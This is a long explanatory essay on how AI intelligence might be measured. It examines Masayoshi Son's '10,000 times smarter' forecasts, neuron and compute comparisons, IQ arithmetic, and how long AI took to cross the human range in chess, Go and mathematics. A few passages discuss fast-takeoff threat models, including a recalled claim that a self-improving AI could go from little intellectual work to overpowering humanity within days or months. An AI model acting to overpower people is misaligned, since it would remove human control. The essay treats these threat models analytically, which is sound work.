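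Any general-purpose machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so an environment's complexity measured on two machines never differs by more than the length of the translator needed. For very complex environments, a few hundred bits are a small part of the total. The weights can still differ greatly, because a 100-bit translator allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent could. Even an agent that always repeats the same action would therefore score close to the maximum on some machine. That machine would be contrived, but the theory has no agreed rule for excluding it.

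Legg and Joel Veness produced a practical approximation in 2011. They chose a very small programming language as the reference machine, generated random programs in it to serve as environments, and averaged the rewards that several simple learning algorithms earned. More sophisticated algorithms generally scored higher. The scores depend on the choice of language, just as scores on other tests depend on the choice of questions.

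Placing people on the scale would raise another problem, because human skills suit a particular world, with other people, languages and solid objects in it. Any program that simulates an office closely enough to test an accountant is probably thousands of bits long, and even an environment of 1,000 bits has a weight of only 2^(−1000). Nearly all of a person's score would therefore come from tiny abstract games, and a simple program that played those games well could outscore the accountant even if it couldn't do any accounting.

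## Claims that AI will be ten or ten thousand times smarter

The universal intelligence measure would give meaning to the claim that an AI is ten times as intelligent as a person, but nobody can calculate that measure. Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, has made such claims for years, usually saying that AGI will be 10 times as intelligent as humans and superintelligence 10,000 times.

### What Son multiplied

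In February 2017 Son told a telecoms conference that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Fortune, 2017). By 2023 he was comparing AI with all humans combined. In *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution*, Son (2023) told shareholders that AI would eventually reach at least 10,000 times "the sum of human intelligence", which he thought was only a few decades away. At the SoftBank World conference that October, according to CNN, he said that AGI would be ten times as intelligent as everyone combined and would arrive within ten years, and that superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years.

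By June 2024, Son was no longer comparing AI with the sum of human intelligence. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), he expected superintelligence to be ten thousand times more intelligent "than humans" in about ten years. He now expected AGI to "only be as great as any human genius". Journalists who covered his remarks to shareholders that month disagreed about whom he was comparing superintelligence with. Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says AI that is 10,000 times smarter than humans* (2024) reported the comparison as "humans", while Daniel's *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (2024) reported it as the most intelligent person on the planet.

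About 8 billion people are alive, so if their intelligence can be added up at all, comparing AI with one typical person instead of everyone together lowers the target by a factor of 8 billion. Yet the number in the headlines stayed at 10,000. The new wording did not last. SoftBank's *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024) summarizes an October 2024 speech in which Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the group's telecoms company, promised AGI with 10 times the intelligence of "humanity" and superintelligence with 10,000 times that of "humankind". Either word could mean everyone together or a typical person. SpaceDaily's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025) reports that Son told South Korea's president in December 2025 that AI would be 10,000 times smarter than "us", which could also mean either.

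Two of Son's statements from June 2026 are hard to reconcile. In an interview with CNBC, he said that superintelligence would arrive within two years. According to 陳's *「超級智慧」即將到來* ("'Superintelligence' is about to arrive"), he also said that within two years AI would surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields of knowledge, and might be ten times as capable as an average person in those fields. The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI' says SoftBank's Son* reports that he still defined superintelligence that month as 10,000 times smarter than a human. An AI ten times as capable as an average person falls short of that definition by a factor of at least 1,000.

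### Goldfish and neurons

In one argument, Son ties the figure of 10,000 to neuron counts. Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024) ("How entrepreneurs live"), a school handout from Tokyo, quotes his October 2023 speech at length. He suggested that a tenfold gap is like the one between humans and monkeys, while a 10,000-fold gap is like the one between humans and goldfish, because a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. He had already used the figure in his July letter, which doesn't mention goldfish, so he may have chosen the comparison to fit the number.

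A ratio of ten thousand is roughly right for the number of neurons in a human brain compared with a small fish's. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain. Hinsch and Zupanc (2007) estimated that an adult zebrafish has about 10 million brain cells of all kinds, so a human has at least 8,600 times as many neurons. A goldfish has a bigger brain and probably more neurons, so the ratio for a goldfish is probably lower.

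Neuron counts work much less well as a unit of intelligence when the comparison includes large mammals:

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Relative to a human | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Relative to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 1 | 16 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 3 | 5.6 billion | About 1/3 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | No count | – | 37 billion | About 2 |
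| Zebrafish | At most 10 million | At most 1/8,600 | No comparable cortex | – |

If intelligence were proportional to the number of neurons in the whole brain, an elephant would be three times as intelligent as a person. About 98% of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which helps control movement, so one might count only neurons in the cortex, which is more involved in reasoning and planning. Counting that way puts people above elephants but makes a pilot whale about twice as intelligent as a person. Someone could look for a third count that puts humans first, but they would be choosing the unit to fit their opinion about which animal is smartest. The elephant figures come from Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), and the whale figure comes from Mortensen and colleagues (2014), who used a different counting method.

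Son's own example also counts against the unit. He opened the speech by asking whether a goldfish could learn what "abc" means. On his figures, 10,000 goldfish have as many neurons as one person, but they still can't learn the alphabet. How the neurons are connected matters, and so does what the animal has learned. Son himself told the same audience that intelligence depends on both hardware, which he equated with the number of neurons, and software, which he equated with learning, but a ratio of neurons covers only the hardware.

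The goldfish comparison also doesn't match his 2023 prediction. He compared one goldfish with one person, but he was forecasting an AI with 10,000 times the intelligence of all people together, or 80 trillion times that of one person. Measured in neurons, a person would compare to that AI as about a thousandth of one neuron compares to a human brain. The goldfish ratio fits his later wording, that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than a single human.

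### Computing power

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted decades ago that machines would overtake people, measured brains in calculations per second. This measure has a true zero, and engineers can state it for any computer.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec compared the retina's image processing with that of computer vision programs and estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

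Kurzweil used such figures to produce a multiple far larger than any of Son's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He estimated human capacity at 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on 10 billion people at 10¹⁶ each, and extrapolated falling prices to get 10³⁵ for the machines.

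Nobody knows the human figure well enough to state a multiple, though the calculation itself is clear. Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020 and found that estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, which is as large as Son's multiple, so a computer that performs 10¹⁷ operations per second could equal one brain or 10,000 of them.

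Existing hardware also shows that computing power is not a sufficient measure of intelligence. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI built a datacenter with 100,000 NVIDIA chips, capable of roughly 10²⁰ operations per second in total. That equals a million human brains by Moravec's estimate and 5,000 by Kurzweil's. By Moravec's estimate, xAI had reached 100 times Son's target, but the chatbot it sold that year was clearly not a million times as intelligent as a human.

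More computing power makes AI models better, but not in proportion. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied how a language model's prediction error, measured as the logarithm of its perplexity, falls as developers use more computing power to train it. By their formula, the error is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing. Training a model with 10,000 times the computing power therefore reduces its error by about 37%. That improvement can be valuable, but the number 10,000 measures the increase in computing power, not the improvement in the model.

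### Why nobody can multiply an IQ

IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by the child's actual age, multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical 12-year-old scored 200. Doubling had a meaning on that scale, at least for children. The quotient doesn't work for adults, because people's test performance stops rising with age. A 40-year-old with ten times the average IQ would need a mental age of 400, which doesn't correspond to any level of test performance.

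Modern tests use a formula based on rank instead:

IQ = 100 + 15*z*

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a person's result is above the average for their age group. Test makers fit the results to a bell curve, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity:

| IQ | *z* | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
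| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |

IQ ranks people against one another, so an IQ of ten or a thousand times the average doesn't correspond to a rank anyone could hold. A score of about 195 represents the highest-scoring person alive. Even that is an extrapolation, because the makers of the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test based its scores on 2,200 people and stopped the scale at 160. Ten times the average IQ is 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would score that high, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Son's 2017 prediction of 1,000 times the average works out to an IQ of 100,000.

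IQ has no true zero, so some people multiply something else. In *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, an online forum thread, readers try to interpret a remark by the historian Richard Carrier about people "ten times smarter" than he is. For a person at the 90th percentile, with an IQ of about 119, "ten times smarter" could mean ten times rarer, or one person in 100, which is an IQ of about 135. It could also mean multiplying the logarithm of the odds of outscoring a randomly chosen person by ten. Those odds are 9 to 1 at the 90th percentile, so they would become 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, which is an IQ of about 193. Both methods are consistent, but their results differ by 58 points. If smarter means rarer, "10,000 times smarter" than this person is an IQ of about 164, a level that some 80,000 living people would reach.

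### AI systems that take IQ tests

AI models do get IQ scores. The website TrackingAI, run by the journalist Maxim Lott, gives them puzzles from Mensa Norway's online test, described in words for models that can't see images. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it, which about one person in 120 would reach. On a similar test that Lott had kept off the internet, o3 scored 116, which about one person in seven would reach. Some of the 20-point difference may come from public test puzzles that were in o3's training data. Later models can beat o3's score on the public test by at most nine points, because its scale ends at 145.

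Even a score on unseen puzzles doesn't mean the same thing for an AI as for a person. Psychologists can use a few dozen abstract puzzles to predict a person's other abilities because people who do well on them also tend to do well on vocabulary, memory and schoolwork. Abilities go together differently in AI. In Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, for example, GPT-5 got 7 points out of 10 for solving unfamiliar problems but none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that in a person would mean a severe brain injury.

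The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), using a deliberately absurd number. He wrote that if we somehow learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. We wouldn't even know whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it might be a set of special-purpose programs that were superb at IQ questions and useless for nearly everything else. Miyakawa seems to agree about the tests, if not about the conclusion. After giving his multiples in October 2024, he added that people would soon be unable to measure intelligence with known methods such as IQ tests. If so, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the multiple was 10,000 or 10.

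### Multiples that do have a unit

Some claims that AI will be "10,000 times" smarter can be true or false, because two of the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes involve something that can be counted.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. In Bostrom's example, which happens to use Son's number, a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In an eight-hour day it would do 80,000 hours of thinking, which is about 40 years of full-time work. This is a ratio of times, so it can be measured with a clock.

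But the speed-up applies only to the thinking. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, of which nine are thinking and one is waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking takes about eight hours but the waiting still takes a year, so the whole project goes about ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time is fixed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster. With *f* = 0.1, the speed-up of the whole job stays below 10 however large *k* is.

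A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or system. Son's 2024 letter comes close to this idea, because he expected superintelligence to grow out of a network of AGI models that stimulate each other, each about as good as a human genius. If the network had 10,000 models, "10,000 times" would simply be the number of models. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines number and speed, with millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

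As with Ngo's groups of experts, adding copies of the same mind helps most with work that divides easily. If a proof depends on an idea that none of the copies can have, more copies won't produce that idea.

Output per day is even easier to measure, but a ten-thousandfold gain in it is much less impressive. A professional translator manages perhaps 2,500 words a day. Ten thousand times that is 25 million words, or about 290 a second, which a handful of language models running in parallel can produce. By that measure, machines passed Son's number some time ago without becoming superintelligent. Son also writes in his letter that superintelligence could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, so if deaths fell in proportion, there would be about 120. Governments could measure that drop, but a 10,000-fold gain in safety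 isn't a 10,000-fold gain in intelligence, since a worldwide speed limit of walking pace might achieve most of it without any intelligence.

Bostrom's remaining form, *quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". It would have ideas that people could not reach with any amount of time or help. The goldfish comparison suggests this form, since no amount of extra time would teach the fish the alphabet. It is the only one of the three forms without a unit of measurement. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually build the other two, so a system that began with a measurable lead in speed might end up with a lead in quality that nobody could express as a multiple.

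### Ten thousand as a figure of speech

Son's multiples may not be meant as measurements, so it may be pedantic to ask him for a unit. One commenter in the forum thread replies to the arithmetic that "10 times" just means "a lot", and people do call one restaurant a hundred times better than another without calculating anything. Son's own usage supports this reading. In October 2026 the host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone reminded him of his prediction of 10,000 times within ten years. According to 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* ("Latest interview with SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son"), he answered that however you define it, a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt. He may have meant at least a thousand, but someone reporting a measurement would normally explain why the figure had changed from 10,000 to 1,000.

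Son's formal letters also omit the number. SoftBank Group's *Message from Our CEO* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the human brain. *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), which he signed on the day he spoke to shareholders, describes it as AI that would "far surpass" human intelligence. Writing 10,000 instead of "far" would have given shareholders no more information.

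Taken literally, the 2023 forecast of 10 times in ten years and 10,000 times in twenty implies that AI's intelligence would rise a thousandfold in the second decade, or about double every year. If the figures are loose talk, the forecast means only that superintelligence would be well above AGI and AGI at or above human level. That could still turn out to be wrong, but it implies no growth rate, and an investor can't conclude from it that superintelligence would be worth a thousand times as much as AGI.

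Son has also made a forecast that could be checked against financial accounts. In the 2025 letter, he expected a small number of leading superintelligence companies to generate value equal to at least 5% of the world's economic output within ten years, perhaps with profit margins approaching 50%. Like the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed on, this figure measures earnings, and AI systems of very different abilities could reach it.

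## How wide the range from ordinary to exceptional humans is

Shane Legg would count an AI as AGI if it could do whatever a typical adult can do, whereas Demis Hassabis would require it to match Einstein. How long AI takes to get from the first level to the second depends partly on how far apart ordinary and exceptional people are. If the gap is small, a developer that reaches the lower target will soon reach the higher one, so the choice between them hardly matters.

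### One picture, two claims

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the gap in intelligence between ordinary and exceptional humans is tiny. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew two horizontal lines. The first shows intelligence as it looks in everyday life, with the "village idiot" at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side a little further along, and then continues a long way to the right.

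Distance along this longer line represents differences in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky thinks that only minor "engine tweaks" separate them, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who saw the picture at a conference in 2006, objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky reserves that end for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that his examples come from science fiction, which isn't evidence. His better argument is that the brain is inefficient. Evolution adapted people to hunt and to argue over food, and they need their full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers. A mind designed for physics could presumably do much better.

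Nick Bostrom used the same picture in *Superintelligence* and in a 2015 TED talk. In the excerpt published by CSER, Cambridge University's existential risk research centre, he describes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, after which, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten."

The picture combines the claim that AI could become much more intelligent than the best humans with the claim that it will cross the human range quickly. Either could be true without the other. AI might take 50 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein and then keep improving for centuries, or it might cross that range in a month and stop just above Einstein because of some limit nobody has noticed.

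The claim about speed also assumes that AI progress covers equal distances along the line in equal times, which the picture doesn't show. The line compares brains, and AI developers don't start with a brain. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky imagined AI creeping past mice and chimpanzees and then crossing the human range in about a month. He doubted it would happen exactly that way, mostly because he expected a self-improving AI to speed up rather than creep.

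### How much better the best people are

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the range is wide, comparing people by what they achieve rather than by their brains. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers may differ by a similar factor, though this is disputed. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. All these people were good enough to be in their field, so the gap between the best of them and a typical adult is presumably even larger.

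AI Impacts concedes that such gaps may be uncommon and may come from training or from skills that have little to do with general intelligence. Shockley's explanation gives another reason for caution. He thought that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to stop and write up the results, and that their effects multiply. Somebody 50% better at all eight would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 25), and somebody only a third better at each would publish about ten times as much.

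This fits a 1935 finding by the psychologist David Wechsler. He compared people near the top and bottom of groups of about 1,000 on capacities that have a true zero, from running speed to memory span, and the best were usually only two or three times as good as the worst. The human range can therefore be narrow for each capacity but very wide for finished work. The wide range is more relevant to most companies' target levels, which are about finished work, while Yudkowsky's picture is about the underlying mental abilities.

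### How long AI took to cross the range

The history of AI gives more direct evidence about how quickly AI crosses the human range, because it doesn't depend on judging how far apart two people are. AI Impacts first estimated that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. For several tasks, it later looked for the year AI reached the level of a human beginner and the year it matched or passed the best humans.

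| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

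These dates are less certain than they look. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the starting rating of about 800 comes from an old graph that gives no sources. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any person's. Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 would be an earlier end point, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about the early programs because they didn't play in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The program Chinook took the 1994 draughts title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew after six draws because he had cancer. For StarCraft, Korzekwa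 (2020) had to rely on conversations with people who write programs for the game. The professional whom DeepMind's AlphaStar beat had finished around 13th in that year's championship. Even if any one of these dates were wrong by five years, the crossing would still have taken about 15 years for StarCraft and longer for the board games.

The exception is classifying photographs, where programs seem to have crossed the human range in about three years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers a test in which the player gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five informally recruited people got a median of 81% right. A program called AlexNet reached about 85% in 2012, and by 2015 another had reached 95.5%, just above the best human score on record, which was set by someone who had practised on a few hundred pictures. People don't train for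 years to classify photographs the way they do for chess, so the top of the human range may be higher than 95% and the crossing may have taken longer.

Medicine provides another example, but only for the upper part of the range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looked at programs that diagnose the disease from photographs of the eye. A 1996 program caught 88% of cases, more than the 82% that eye doctors averaged, but it correctly cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, compared with the doctors' 95%. Google's 2016 system caught about 97% of cases and correctly cleared about 93% of healthy eyes. Johnson estimates that the step from just below expert level to expert level took about ten years, although the two systems are 20 years apart.

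All these figures measure how long the whole field took. A single program can cross the human range much faster. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random chess moves and overtook the strongest existing program after about four hours of training. Bostrom's "few moments" would not be an absurd description of such a training run, but AlphaZero needed a method that researchers had spent decades working towards. When progress depends on slow research, people have years to study AI at intermediate levels, but a general system that learned as AlphaZero did might pass through those levels overnight.

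### Why similar brains settle little

Yudkowsky inferred from the similarity of human brains that the distance between ordinary and exceptional intelligence is short. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that this inference fails, because the smartest people may simply be better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The slowest may have a broken fuel tank, which a mechanic could fix in an afternoon. An inventor whose first home-made car is nearly as fast as that one would still be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket, and so would be wrong to expect to catch up with the rest soon.

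A more extreme example is a person who has just died, whose brain is almost identical to a living one. AI passed the intelligence level of a dead person long ago, but that did not mean it was about to overtake living people.

Grace also suggests why people vary so much. Each generation adds new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence however easy or hard it is to improve on the brain's basic design. AI Impacts therefore warns that variation between people is very weak evidence about how fast AI will progress, whether the range is wide or narrow. The crossing times don't depend on the argument about brains, but they come mostly from board games and from programs that people improved by hand, so they may be a poor guide to an AI that improves itself.

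### Scott Alexander's attempts to reconcile the pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he read Grace's data. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he tried several ways to reconcile the two. He thought harmful mutations could explain why people differ, but not why AI should take decades to cross the range of human ability when the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much larger.

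Perhaps chess is an odd task for a brain. Alexander compares the brain to an expensive gaming computer on which a child is allowed to play only Minecraft. To do her homework, she builds a calculator out of the game's blocks, and it manages only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. If most people play chess in a similarly indirect way, the worst players will be about as bad as possible, and the best will be those who can use more of the brain's real power. AI would then take decades to cross the human range at chess but should quickly cross it at tasks brains evolved to do, such as recognizing objects and moving around them. The photographs fit this prediction. Driving did not, because in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled at a skill level between bad drivers and good ones.

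Alexander also suggested that a machine may be far above humans in some respects and far below them in others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. A self-driving car, for example, has faster reflexes than any person but copes badly with ice or with an animal running into the road. He wondered why the average should fall in that range so often. One of his readers gave a plausible answer: people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, so nobody organizes one for adding up spreadsheets.

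Finally, Alexander considered that the human range might really be enormous. He invented a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee and kept gaining four points a year, it would reach the village idiot after 12 and a half years and Einstein after 50. AI would then spend most of its history within the human range, as chess programs did.

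Alexander looked for a real measure that might play this role and found the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain with its body size. Mice have a quotient of about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2), but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division (five times against three). How wide the steps are therefore depends on which calculation is appropriate, and Alexander said he didn't know.

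An enormous human range would be somewhat reassuring, since AI would need a long time to cross it in areas such as scientific planning or political skill. But Alexander also reasoned that if evolution produced such a huge increase in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. AI could then progress slowly across the human range and still progress very fast above it.

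### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 someone posted on X that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he added that the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet, apparently a reference to his disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano over how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky had thought this more likely to happen by 2025 than Christiano had.

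The concession puzzled several people who discussed it, because they had always taken the picture to be about the vast space above Einstein, and language models had provided no evidence about that. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that his concession was not about the space above. He therefore gave up part of his claim about speed but still held that there is vast room above Einstein.

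How much he conceded depends on what "quickly" meant. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered the claim as being that AI would go from doing almost no intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity in days, weeks or months. Another participant thought that even progress that took ten more years and two theoretical breakthroughs would look almost vertical on the scale of AI's history. Both are reasonable uses of the word, but only the first would leave people no time to react.

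One suggestion in the discussion was that the crossing had been slower than Yudkowsky expected because knowledge can substitute for the ability to learn. A language model has absorbed far more facts and methods than any person, so it can compete with people even though it learns slowly, but adding more knowledge improves it only gradually. If so, Yudkowsky could still be right about learning ability. Chess offers some support, since a person improves much more from 1,000 games than a program does. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a program can easily play millions of games against itself, so researchers have had little reason to make it learn from fewer.

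Another suggestion was that training on human text quickly takes a model to the level of ordinary people and then helps less, because the internet contains a huge amount of ordinary writing and very little by geniuses. Further progress would then need new data or new methods, so it would slow somewhere around the level of ordinary people. METR's time horizons have instead grown faster, doubling about every seven months in the years up to early 2025 and about every four months recently.

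Some participants defended the original picture by arguing that it had not been tested, because language models are not general intelligences of the kind Yudkowsky meant. They expected a real one to still surpass Einstein quickly. This may be correct, but it can't count as a prediction until its supporters say how to recognize the right kind of AI before it crosses the human range.

### Mathematics since 2025

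Alexander once illustrated the fast version of the claim with an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 had proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, has since been proved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Four days after the proof, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls the two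 big open problems in optimization.

Test scores rose just as steeply. Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. An ordinary adult would score zero on it, and so would many people with a mathematics degree, so the gain over those 14 months spans only the top of the human range.

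These results bear mainly on the claim about speed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 4 out of 10 for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, where 10 is the level of a well-educated adult. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years and eight months later. AI thus went from below the level of an educated adult to a result that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years, in less than a tenth of the time chess programs took to cross the human range. That is far slower than Bostrom's few moments, but it is closer to Yudkowsky's original picture than chess suggested, and it makes his 2025 concession look a little premature for mathematics.

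AI's lead over people is patchy even in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematics is unusually good for training AI because a computer can check a proof. Progress has been less impressive where answers are harder to check, as in METR's tasks that call for judgment. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that such mixtures of superhuman and subhuman ability can't be placed on a single scale.

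The new results add much less support to the claim that there is room above human ability. FrontierMath has a maximum score, and people wrote its problems with known answers. The proofs of open problems go beyond what any person had achieved, but mathematicians might have found them eventually, so they don't show how far machines could surpass people. In chess, where ratings can measure ability above the human range, programs didn't slow down as they passed the best human. They gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were crossing the human range, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, reaching 3558.

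## Whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale

Chess ratings can continue past the best human because every game has a result, but intelligence has no such result to rank minds by. Yudkowsky and Bostrom placed the village idiot and Einstein on a single line, which makes sense only if minds can be ordered from less to more intelligent, and several critics deny that they can.

### Equations, ladders and symphonies

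In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that the book treats intelligence as a quantity with a "well-defined, one-dimensional value". In Bostrom's equations, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI improves itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and one of the resulting curves reaches infinity after 18 months. Davis expected Bostrom to call the single scale a simplification, but thought the forecast of a rapid move from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it. He granted that processing speed and memory size are single numbers, but said nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can,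 given enough time.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations and suggested replacing the single number with a profile of many abilities. It then gives a version of the argument, by the philosopher David Chalmers, that doesn't use a total for intelligence. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build still better programmers. If other reasoning abilities tend to rise with programming ability, they will all rise together. As for speed, MIRI answers that saving time is the advantage that matters, since scientists who thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

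Chalmers's version works without a single scale of intelligence, but it depends on the claim that other abilities rise with programming ability. The evidence for that claim is uneven. In METR's tests, for example, models that excel at long programming tasks do poorly at work that calls for judgment.

Kevin Kelly's WIRED essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. There are 40,320 possible orders, and he knows of no scientific evidence for any of them. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. Kelly writes that people tend to picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, when it is more like a symphony, in which many instruments also vary in pitch, tempo and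 color.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, but we can still call some minds smarter than others, even if we can't rank every pair. Similarly, nobody can say whether a champion weightlifter is more athletic than a champion sprinter, but both are clearly more athletic than a toddler.

### Strange intelligence

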